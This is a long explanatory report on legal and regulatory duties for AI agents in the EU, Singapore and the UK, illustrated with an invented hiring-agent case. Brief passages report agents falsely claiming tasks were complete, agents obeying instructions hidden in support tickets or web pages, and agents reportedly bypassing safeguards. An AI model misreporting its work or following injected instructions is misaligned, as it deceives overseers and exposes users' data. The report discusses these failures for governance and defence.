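# Governance obligations for AI agents that use tools, delegate tasks and change components

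## What AI agents do and which parties have duties

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, acting on other systems with little or no human approval between steps. For example, while a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can look up the order, work out whether the shop owes the customer money, and issue the refund. Companies use agents to write and test software, answer customers, process invoices and sort job applications. Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks.

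The governance of AI agents consists of the duties that laws, regulators, voluntary frameworks and contracts place on the people and companies that build, supply and use them. The main statute is the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). Such rules are hard to apply to agents because one task can pass through the software of four or five companies before anyone relies on the result, and any of those companies may change its part along the way. It is also unsettled whether a duty applies to each piece of text the model produces or to what the agent does with that text and finally delivers.

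### The parts of an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that build or buy agents. The framework lists eight components of a typical agent, including the six described here. The model, usually a large language model, processes input and generates the next step. Instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Planning is the model's trained ability to lay out the steps a task needs. Tools are software outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database, a payment service or a web browser. Protocols are shared formats for connecting agents to tools, as in Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, or to one another, as in Google's Agent2Agent Protocol.

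The other two components are for safety. Controls include limits on what the agent may see or change (access controls), checks on its behaviour before, during or after a step (guardrails), and points at which a person must give approval. Logging and monitoring record what happened.

A language model on its own produces only text. When the model requests a tool call, separate software called the runtime checks the agent's permissions, makes the call and returns the result to the model. An output is a single response from the model, such as a request to call a tool. An action is a step that reads from or changes something outside the model. The work product is the finished result that someone relies on. The trace is the ordered record of outputs, tool calls, hand-offs and approvals during one task.

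### An invented example: the retailer's hiring agent

In this hypothetical example, a retailer with shops in the EU and the UK buys a hiring agent from a software vendor. The vendor built the agent on a general-purpose model licensed from a model developer, and runs the agent on a cloud company's agent platform. A recruiter at the retailer asks the agent to choose eight people to interview from 400 applicants for a shop manager job.

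The model outputs a plan, then a request for the applications. The runtime checks that the agent may read the applicant database and fetches the applications, which is the agent's first action. Next, the model scores and ranks all 400 applications. The ranking changes nothing outside the agent, but it largely determines whose applications a person will ever look at. The agent then sends the top 20 applicants' personal details to a background-check service that another company runs. After the service replies, the agent writes its work product, a shortlist of eight applicants with a reason for each. The recruiter reads and approves the shortlist.

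The agent then delegates the interview scheduling to another firm's scheduling agent. Delegation passes on some authority along with the task, in this case to see the interviewers' calendars and write to the eight applicants. The scheduling agent exchanges messages with the applicants and books the times.

Some months later the vendor replaces the model with a newer one. The recruiter's screen looks the same, but the new model may rank the same 400 people differently.

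An error at any step affects the steps that follow. If the agent sends the background-check service the wrong date of birth, the service may report on a different person, and the shortlist, the approval and the invitations will all be based on that report. IMDA gives the example of a model that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock.

### What an agent can do, and how freely

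IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions it can take, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to reach the goal. Tools and permissions determine the action-space. An agent may have access only to a sandbox (a sealed environment that cannot affect other systems), to the company's internal systems, or to outside services as well, and in each case the access may be read-only or also allow writing. An agent that operates a computer and browser has an especially wide action-space because it can click and type wherever a person could. Autonomy depends on the instructions, which may prescribe a detailed procedure or leave the agent to use its own judgement, and on how closely people are involved. Human involvement ranges from approving every action to only observing, and perhaps auditing afterwards.

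An agent can have a lot of autonomy but little power to change things, or the reverse. A software agent might search and read every file on its own initiative to find a fault, but be unable to change any of them. Another might be able to modify files and browse the web, but need approval at each step.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, adjusted the autonomy and action-space of an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but its autonomy is reduced because an engineer must approve the fix before it runs. Its action-space is narrower because it takes no part in the last 10%, which covers security changes and releases of live software.

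The recruiter's approval of the shortlist limits the hiring agent's autonomy at one point but does not restrict its action-space. By the time she sees a name, the agent has already sent 20 people's details to the background-check company.

### Several agents on one task

Many systems divide the work among several agents. In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates specialists and calls each as needed. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand over to one another. Designers also mix these patterns. For example, the professional services firm PwC Singapore drafts sections of internal reports with three agents that work mainly in sequence but can loop back to retrieve more material.

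Dividing the work has a safety advantage, since each agent can hold only the tools and permissions its part needs. It also brings new ways to fail, because agents on the same task may interpret the user's intent differently, and IMDA warns that groups of agents can behave in ways that cannot be predicted from tests of each agent alone.

The hiring agent resembles a supervisor with one specialist under it, except that the specialist belongs to another company. The retailer and the vendor may be unable to see how the scheduling agent works, and IMDA notes that testing becomes harder when agents cross an organisational boundary. The hand-off is also hard to classify as either tool use or delegation, because a supervisor agent can call another agent much as it would call a database.

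### The parties and their EU roles

IMDA describes six kinds of party involved in supplying and using agents. The EU AI Act assigns duties according to a different set of roles. According to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

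| Party | Its work | In the hiring example | Role under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | The company that licenses its model to the vendor | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Platform provider | Supplies the environment for building and running agents | The cloud company | None from hosting alone |
| System provider | Assembles the agent and sells it | The vendor | Provider of an AI system |
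| Tool supplier | Runs software that the agent calls | The background-check company | Usually none, unless the tool is itself an AI system |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work | The retailer | Deployer |
| End user | Works with the agent day to day | The recruiter | None of her own; she acts for the retailer |

The applicants are not in the table, although the agent's work affects them most. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that "users" and "affected persons" are not actors under the Act. If the scheduling firm built its agent, the firm is that agent's provider. Whether the firm or the retailer deploys it depends on whose authority the agent works under, and the two companies could easily disagree about that.

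When a vendor builds an agent on another company's model, the EU AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model developer is responsible for the model under one chapter of the Act, while the vendor is responsible for the agent as a system, under a different chapter if the system is high-risk. High-risk systems are those that the Act subjects to its strictest design and oversight rules because of their intended use.

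One company can hold several of these roles. Tencent, the Chinese technology group, develops AI models, builds a coding agent called CodeBuddy and has its own engineers use it, which makes it a model developer, a system provider and a deployer. The EU definitions lead to the same overlap because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. If the retailer had built the hiring agent in-house, it would be both provider and deployer. It would also be a provider if it had paid a contractor to develop the agent and then put it into service under its own name.

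Overlap can change which authority supervises a party, as well as the party's duties. If one corporate group develops both the general-purpose model and the agent built on it, the European Parliament and Council have given the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory arm for AI, exclusive competence over the agent's provider, with some exceptions. A deployer outside the group stays under national supervision. The AI Office could therefore supervise the vendor of the hiring agent, if the vendor trained its own model, while a national authority supervises the retailer.

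### How binding each kind of rule is

A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. The EU AI Act is an example, and authorities can enforce it with fines or by ordering a system off the market.

Regulators' guidance explains how an authority interprets a statute. On 20 July 2026 the European Commission issued guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, which the law firm William Fry, in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, describes as the Commission's first comprehensive interpretation of them. Such guidelines are not binding, but a company that departs from them needs to be ready to justify doing so. Greenberg Traurig, in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, says they have "considerable practical importance", and member states must take Commission guidelines into account when they set up and apply penalties.

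Voluntary frameworks carry no penalties. IMDA's voluntary framework collects good practice, with case studies, and invites companies to submit more. The EU's codes of practice are a mixed case. The European Parliament and Council describe the codes' legal effect as limited, but the provider of a general-purpose model may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Contracts normally bind only the parties that make them. The retailer's agreement with the vendor might require 30 days' notice before any change of model, but the applicants would normally have no right to enforce that term. IMDA advises organisations to check their contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if they find gaps. Companies can agree by contract which of them does the work and which pays, but a provider keeps its duties under the statute whatever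 the contract says.

The law can also require a contract. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools or other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A contract between the vendor and the background-check company is optional today, but will be legally required once the high-risk rules apply to the agent.

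### How the EU AI Act covers agents without naming them

The Act does not mention agents in its definitions or duties. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues match agents to each element of this definition. Varying autonomy covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that runs alone. Adaptiveness covers an agent that accumulates memory. An agent that sends emails or alters a database influences its environment. However, the definition focuses on outputs and includes actions only as the influence those outputs have.

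The European Commission likewise states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, that agents are "not a separate category" and that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model suffice to cover them. The rules for both therefore apply, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Commission adds that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. A high level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra risk-management duties.

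The Act uses the word "agentic" in one place, an annex that the legislators added in July 2026. The annex lists codes for the technologies that a conformity assessment body, an organisation that checks high-risk systems, is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The code creates no duty for anyone who builds or uses an agent.

The rules that apply to an agent depend mostly on its use. Nannini and colleagues name three variables: the domain, the type of external action, and whose rights the action affects. A customer-service agent may share nearly all its code with a hiring agent but will often face only transparency duties under the Act. The hiring agent falls under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

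It is less certain how well this coverage will work. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission calls its own thinking on agents "only preliminary" and that legal experts doubt how far regulators' powers extend. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents. The July guidelines partly filled that gap by treating agents as one kind of system that interacts with people. But in mid-November the AI Office still wanted advice on agents, among other topics, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Companies may therefore have little official guidance on how the Act applies to their agents, even when they are confident that it does.

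### The timetable

The Act applies in stages. Its high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the Act's prohibitions; duties on staff's AI literacy |
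| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50; enforcement of the Act begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices |

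In December 2026, the vendor and the retailer have no high-risk duties under the Act, but other duties already apply. Providers of systems that deal directly with people must tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists AI agents as an example of such systems. The scheduling agent writes to applicants, so its provider has this duty. The ranking agent never contacts applicants, so this duty does not require anyone to tell them that software ranked them. EU data protection law, which Nannini and colleagues also list for recruitment agents, has its own rules on automated decisions, and these are already in force.

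Agents already on the market get a further concession. If the vendor first sold its hiring agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to that agent only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Later copies of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Switching the agent to a new AI model in 2028 might therefore bring it under the high-risk rules, regardless of the Act's separate test of substantial modification. Without such a change, the retailer could keep ranking applicants with the old agent for years and never come under those rules.

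## Outputs, actions and work products: what a duty attaches to

When the recruiter in the hiring example approves the shortlist, she checks eight names and the reasons for them. By then the agent has read 400 applications, ranked everyone and sent 20 people's details to another company. Whether her approval is enough depends on whether the retailer has to answer for what the model wrote, what the agent did or what it delivered.

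### Three things to check

An output is a single response from the model, and it changes nothing until a person or software uses it. An action may also change nothing. For example, opening a confidential file is an action, and it can break a rule even if the agent doesn't edit the file.

A document is a work product if someone relies on it as the finished result. The ranking of 400 applicants is only an output while it stays inside the agent. It becomes a work product if two candidates drop out and the recruiter phones the next two people on the list. The same text can also go from output to action to work product, as when the model drafts a rejection email, the runtime sends it, and the applicant reads it and accepts another job.

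| Object | What a check can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Whether a text is accurate, biased or indiscreet; whether the model has requested a forbidden tool call | Whether the call ran, and what it changed |
| Action | What the agent read, sent or changed, and whether it had permission | Whether the ranking was fair, or the final result any good |
| Work product | Whether the result is correct, complete and fit for use | What the agent read or disclosed on the way |

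An agent's message that it has finished a task is only an output. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported tasks as complete while the state of the system contradicted them. Someone who read only the messages would have passed those tasks. A record of actions is also not enough on its own. It would show that the hiring agent fetched 400 applications, but not that the model marked down everyone with a career gap.

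### The argument for a shift

Some writers conclude that governance should move from outputs to actions. Signé and Yee Amezaga, in *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, describe how agents strain existing governance models. A Chinese commentary on their article, Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), or "From governing models to governing behaviour", puts the conclusion bluntly: the central question is no longer what the model said, but what the system did, why it was allowed to, and who should answer for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

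1. Many AI rules assume that a person reads an output before anything happens.
2. Agents act between the outputs that people read.
3. Whether a step is lawful can depend on earlier steps.
4. So approving outputs one by one cannot establish that an agent complied with the law.

Decent evidence suggests that rule-makers expected a person to read a system's outputs. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) argues that existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, were designed for systems whose outputs human operators review. Nannini and colleagues find that a draft international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, also assumes that a system presents separate outputs to a reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores how far six regimes of AI regulation cover eight layers of a system. The four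 older layers, which include source data and the model, average 1.9, and the four agentic layers average 1.0. On the layer for the agent itself, four of the six regimes score zero. The other two, a voluntary framework that refers to agentic use and a standard that counts autonomy among its risk factors, score one point each.

Those reasons suggest that express mention of agents or autonomy raises the scores, but a general law can bind agents without mentioning them. The EU AI Act covers more than outputs. Article 13 requires that deployers of high-risk systems can interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and Article 14 requires that people can monitor the system's operation and interrupt it, where that is appropriate and proportionate. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act does not require human intervention before every decision. The premise about a human reader therefore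 fits much oversight guidance but only part of the Act.

Agents clearly act while nobody is looking, but how much they do unseen is partly a design choice. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports agents taking anything from a handful of steps to thousands on one task. According to Huxiu, an agent may need only a few seconds for a series of tool calls, while a human review takes minutes or hours. Every tool call begins as an output, the model's request, which the runtime can hold until a person or another program has checked it. A company can therefore check every action before it happens if it accepts the delay, though Huxiu notes that confirming each step cancels the efficiency that made the agent attractive.

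The most important premise is that whether an action breaks a rule can depend on the steps before it. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. In another of their examples, a customer-service agent opens a support ticket containing an attacker's hidden instructions, follows them, and discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering queries are both part of the agent's job. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a series of individually permitted actions can together break a rule about the state of the system.

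The email is unlawful by itself because it discloses confidential data, but a reviewer who sees only the email may be unable to tell that the data is confidential. She needs to know where the agent got it. The premise therefore concerns evidence as much as law. It also does not apply to many rules. A ban on deleting the customer database applies to a single step whatever came before, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that a simple filter can catch an email containing a social security number.

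Approving outputs one by one cannot establish compliance with a rule that depends on history if the approver sees each output without that history. An approver who sees the history may do well, and Kaptein and colleagues themselves write that a person with the accumulated context can exercise judgement that no formal policy can replicate. Their worries about human approval are mostly practical: requests pile up, a violation may already have happened before the request arrives, and an attacker can lead an agent to the approval point through innocent-looking steps. They propose software that checks each proposed step against the trace so far, but their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

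### Existing law and conduct

Outside AI-specific rules, the law has always regulated more than what computers say. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the processing of personal data, which it defines as any operation or set of operations on the data, including retrieval, use and disclosure. The hiring agent processes data when it fetches the applications and again when it sends 20 people's details to the background-check company, whatever the model wrote in between. In consumer law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly covers a trader's acts, omissions and courses of conduct. If a shop's agent keeps redirecting customers until they give up on a refund, the course of conduct can be unfair even if each message is polite and accurate.

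"Set of operations" and "course of conduct" both describe sequences, so the law has long judged steps in the light of other steps.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system counts decisions as outputs, so a decision to reject an applicant is an output even if the agent carries it out by changing a database record. An engineer would call the model's text an output and the database change an action. A legal duty about outputs may therefore cover much of what people have in mind when they ask for duties about actions.

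The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes a broader argument from the licensing of creative works. It argues that existing statutes and case law still determine whether a licensing agreement is valid when agents handle the deal, however new the method. It accepts that courts may have to adapt some doctrines. Nannini and colleagues take a similar position. They argue that EU legislators deliberately regulated systems by function so that the definition would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed, and that the framework already addresses the risks of agents "in principle".

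Others think agents strain existing law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU AI Act, drafted before agents were in wide use, faces significant obstacles in dealing with failures in autonomous tasks, misuse by malicious actors and unequal access to the economic benefits of agents. It concludes that policymakers need to change course soon. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says that the classical legal remedies for delegated authority (bonuses, monitoring and sanctions) assume actions that people can understand and decisions made at human speed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that the UK government may have to modify the common law or extend regulators' remits to cover what agents do.

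Partnership on AI, a non-profit, treats existing international law as a foundation for governing agents and also examines where that law falls short.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a rule applies to an agent with whether anyone can follow or enforce it in practice. The GDPR's rule that a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, for example, still applies when the company uses an agent. But Fu Xinhua of Beijing Jiaotong University, whose work Huxiu cites, observes that new data keeps arriving while an agent runs and may shape its next steps, even when the agent stays within its permissions. The company therefore has trouble specifying at the start which data the task will need. Testing poses a similar problem. In the workshop report *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) find many existing evaluation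 methods ill-suited to systems that act over time.

The existing-law view seems right that data protection law and, from December 2027, the high-risk rules cover nearly everything the hiring agent does. The critics are right that proving compliance is much harder for the agent than it was for a program that printed a score. Unequal access to agents is a separate complaint, because the present rules were not written to provide equal access and no interpretation of the word "output" would make them do so.

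### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

There is also a statistical reason for not judging outputs singly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent of one another. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, or about 60.5%.

An agent that did 100 such tasks a day would make at least one mistake in about 40 of them, although an inspector who sampled single steps would find 99% of the steps correct. To complete 99% of these tasks without error, the agent could make only about one mistake in every 5,000 steps, an accuracy of about 99.98%.

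The figures change if errors cluster or are corrected. In the table below, each step still has a 1% chance of an initial error.

| Assumption | Chance that all 50 steps are right | Average errors left per task |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 60.5% | 0.5 |
| Errors always come together: either no step is wrong or all 50 are | 99% | 0.5 |
| Two errors never fall in the same task | 50% | 0.5 |
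| A check repairs half of all errors at once | 77.8% | 0.25 |
| A check repairs 90% of all errors at once | 95.1% | 0.05 |

Clustered errors make a perfect run more likely, but the average number of errors stays the same, so the bad runs get much worse. Clustering can also occur across tasks. If the hiring agent's model consistently misreads foreign qualifications, most shortlists may contain no error even though the model makes an error about nearly every applicant with a foreign degree.

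An early mistake can also cause later ones, as in IMDA's example of an invented stock figure that leads to wrong orders. If 99% is the chance that a step is right when all earlier steps were right, the chance of a perfect run is still 60.5%. But the other 39.5% of runs may do more damage, because one error may become ten.

Correction helps a great deal if it comes in time and the checker does not tend to make the same mistakes as the agent. A second copy of the same model might fix random errors but approve every foreign degree that the agent misread. Fixing a wrong figure before the next step is easier than retrieving personal details that the agent has already sent to another company.

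These numbers are illustrations, not measurements of any agent. Real steps differ in difficulty, and many mistakes do no harm. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* also documents compliance failures and relates them to framing, context and social signals, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. The arithmetic does show that a company cannot infer the reliability of a task from the accuracy of its outputs, so it has to test whole tasks. IMDA recommends this. It also advises organisations to test the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final output, and to repeat the tests because the same input can produce different behaviour.

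Even a perfect score would leave a legal question open, because a step can be right for the task and still be unlawful.

### Judging only the finished work

If checking outputs one by one is not enough, a company might prefer to check only the work product the agent delivers. People rely on that product, and a manager can read it, whereas few managers want to read the thousands of steps behind it. Similarly, clients rarely ask to see every page a consultant opened.

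But suppose the retailer asks an agent for a report on pay in its shops. The agent opens personnel files that it has no right to read, then writes an accurate report of average pay that identifies nobody. An expert could check every figure and find nothing wrong, but neither the quality of the report nor the manager's approval would undo the improper access.

An agent may read only files it is allowed to read, call only approved tools, and still deliver a shortlist that discriminates against women. Reviewing the agent's permissions would not reveal the discrimination.

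A trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies is a real but less clear-cut case. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that, over about four months from August 2025, the partners tested agents that operate a computer and browser. They tried using the agents to check government websites for faults, test the safety of chatbots, and help citizens apply for social assistance. In the social assistance test, they gave the agent personal information that the application did not require, to see whether the agent would leave it out. According to IMDA, which took part, the agent included needless details in a significant number of cases. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* adds that the agent only occasionally asked a person to confirm before doing so.

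The trial went well as a test of the task: the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reports that the agent could guide applicants or social workers through a complex process. It went rather badly on data protection, because an application can be complete, truthful and successful and still disclose more about a family than the office needs to know.

This is weaker evidence than the pay report against checking the work product, because the needless details were in the application itself. A careful reviewer who knew what the form required could have deleted them before the agent submitted it, though she could not have found out why they were there. The testers could partly find out, because they had logged the agent's reasoning at each step. In some of the logged reasoning, the agent treated the details as relevant, and in some it assumed that it had to include everything it had received. IMDA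 notes that such findings make it possible to give the agent more specific instructions. The log is not conclusive, however, because a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what produced its behaviour.

A review of the application would also have missed risks that were not visible in it. The agent worked from screenshots, which can capture identity numbers or financial details that happen to be on the screen. It also occasionally misread text on a page as instructions and went to other, potentially malicious websites. The published accounts show that these failures occur but give no failure rates, so a ministry cannot use them to estimate how often to expect such failures.

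When an auditor signs an opinion or a lawyer signs a court filing, the signature covers both the finished document and something about how it was produced, so neither is a precedent for judging finished work alone. The public relies on an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts without seeing the working papers, but an audit report under international standards also states that the auditor followed those standards, which govern how auditors plan, supervise and document their work. Likewise, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports it. The signature also does not excuse unlawful conduct along the way, so an auditor who broke into an office to get the ledgers would have committed a crime even if the audit was accurate.

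The recruiter who approves the shortlist is in a weaker position than the auditor if she sees only names and reasons. To sign as the auditor does, she would need to know at least which data the agent used and how it ranked people. She also decides later than the engineers at Dayos, who approve a fix before it runs and so can prevent the harm by refusing. By the time she can refuse the shortlist, the 20 applicants' details have already gone.

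### An inventory of external actions

If a company is responsible for its agent's actions, it needs to know which actions the agent can take. Nannini and colleagues consider this the provider's most basic task, ahead of deciding what type of agent it has built. They want an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data that flows through it, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect, because each external action may trigger a different law.

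Their method asks four questions about each tool:

- Does it process personal data? If so, the GDPR applies.
- Does it connect to a smart device or a related service? The EU Data Act may apply.
- Does it publish or moderate content on an online platform? The Digital Services Act may apply.
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance? That sector's rules may apply.

For the hiring agent, the first question covers the applicant database, the background-check service and the interviewers' calendars, all of which contain personal data. If the vendor later lets the agent post vacancies on a jobs platform, the third question also applies. The company can do this work before anything goes wrong, and without settling what counts as an agent.

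An inventory is also easier to manage than a list of everything an agent might do. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps can follow up to *k*^*n* different paths, so ten tools used over six steps allow up to a million. A company can examine ten tools one at a time, but it cannot test a million sequences by hand. But because the inventory treats each tool separately, it would list the database and the email account without showing that the agent might read data from one and leak it through the other. It also goes out of date if the agent finds and connects to new tools while it runs.

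The four questions are about tools, so they also don't cover the hiring agent's ranking of the 400 applicants, which involves no tool call but is probably the step that matters most to the applicants. Nannini and colleagues address the ranking at an earlier stage of their procedure, when the provider classifies the agent by its use and finds recruitment on the Act's high-risk list. A company that adopted the inventory but skipped the classification would have a thorough record of the agent's emails but no record of its ranking.

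The inventory is a proposal for complying with several laws at once, and no statute prescribes it in this form. Its four questions leave out consumer and equality law, which a retailer would have to add.

### Duties accumulate

EU law still attaches duties to outputs as well as to actions. The transparency duties that took effect in August 2026 include a requirement that providers mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. This duty on outputs began to apply just as companies were adopting agents in large numbers. The GDPR applied to retrieval and disclosure years before anyone sold a hiring agent. Agents have made it possible for one piece of software to trigger all of these duties within a few minutes.

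The hiring agent's work triggers all three kinds of duty. The ranking is an output, and from December 2027 the high-risk rules will require the vendor to control its accuracy and the risk of bias. The transfer to the background-check company is an action, and the retailer already needs a lawful basis for it. The shortlist is a work product, and if it excludes people because of their sex or ethnic origin, the retailer may have broken equality law even if the model and every tool worked as designed. The recruiter's approval applies mainly to the shortlist. Meeting one of these duties does not satisfy the others.

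*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a synthesis of research on evaluating and governing agents, finds that control over an agent can fail even when its text outputs look fine, and that completing the task is not enough to make an agent trustworthy. It assigns some obligations to the moment of action and others to design, audit or human oversight. A rule against sending data abroad, for instance, might need software that blocks the transfer as the agent attempts it. Bias in a ranking may become visible only when an auditor compares hundreds of past shortlists.

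A duty to get something right does not always require a person to check it each time. A company that inspected every output, action and work product would gain little from using an agent, and tired reviewers would soon approve everything. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore suggests approving higher-risk actions in advance and reviewing lower-risk ones afterwards if someone can reverse the outcome and affected people have a means of redress. Under that approach, the retailer could let the agent book interviews without approval and check a sample each week, but require approval before any applicant's details leave the company. The retailer would still be answerable for a badly handled booking that nobody had checked.

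## Who is responsible when an agent acts

Suppose the scheduling agent in the hiring example tells an applicant that she has the job, when it should only have offered her an interview. She resigns from her current job and then learns that the retailer has hired someone else. "Who is responsible?" could mean three things. Compliance concerns the precautions, such as testing the agent, that each company had to take before the message went out. Attribution concerns whether the message counts as the retailer's own job offer. Compensation concerns who has to pay for her lost wages.

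Different companies can bear different kinds of responsibility for an agent's actions. A regulator can fine a firm for skipping precautions even if nobody lost anything, while a firm that took every precaution may still have to honour what its agent agreed. The claim that "the deployer is responsible" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the kind of responsibility. UK regulators said a good deal about responsibility for agents in autumn 2026, mostly about compliance.

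### What UK regulators expect

On 8 October 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, announced that it had contacted several companies that develop AI, because agents had reportedly bypassed safeguards. Richard Nevinson, who directs the ICO's work on regulating technology, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Mark Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, stresses that the ICO has made enquiries but has not found anyone in breach.

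The ICO seems less sure who has to comply. Data protection law puts most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO's call for evidence asked who counts as the controller of an agent's processing. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts must consider where relevant.

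The ICO also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement about personal AI agents, which act for consumers. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, drawing on press reports, quotes the regulators as saying that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

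The DRCF (2026) members wrote to ministers on 16 November. According to KBY Technologies' report of the letter, companies must meet their legal obligations before they launch a personal agent, including checking whether they need authorisation. They must also guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations, and leave users in control. Banks and telecoms firms keep their duties to customers who act through an agent.

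The CMA enforces consumer law. It issued its guidance on agents in March and revised it in October. In the March text, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA expects the business to:

- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions;
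- train and test the agent, or check that the supplier has done so;
- have a person regularly check the agent's decisions;
- fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

For a refund agent, this means someone with suitable experience should regularly check its decisions against customers' statutory rights and the shop's returns policy.

The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the guidance as placing legal responsibility on the business that deploys the agent, not on the company that designed or trained the model. This reading goes further than the March text, which makes the business responsible even if someone else built the agent but does not excuse the builder.

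The CMA's later actions also fit a broader reading. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers of such agents must explain the agents' risks and limitations, let customers easily control their access and autonomy, and avoid terms that surprise customers "about where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA. Meta deals directly with Muse's users, so it owes them consumer-law duties as a trader, just as a shop owes them to its customers when it uses a refund agent bought from another company.

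The FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds its AI or buys it. They should be able to show that they understand how autonomous the system is, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. The FCA's binding Consumer Duty already requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that, for agents, complying with existing rules includes establishing how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have handed over.

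A bank may also have to deal with a customer's agent. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders.

Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation too. The regulator warns that calling a business a technology provider does not remove that need (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). An app that only compares loans might become a regulated service when an update lets it apply for them.

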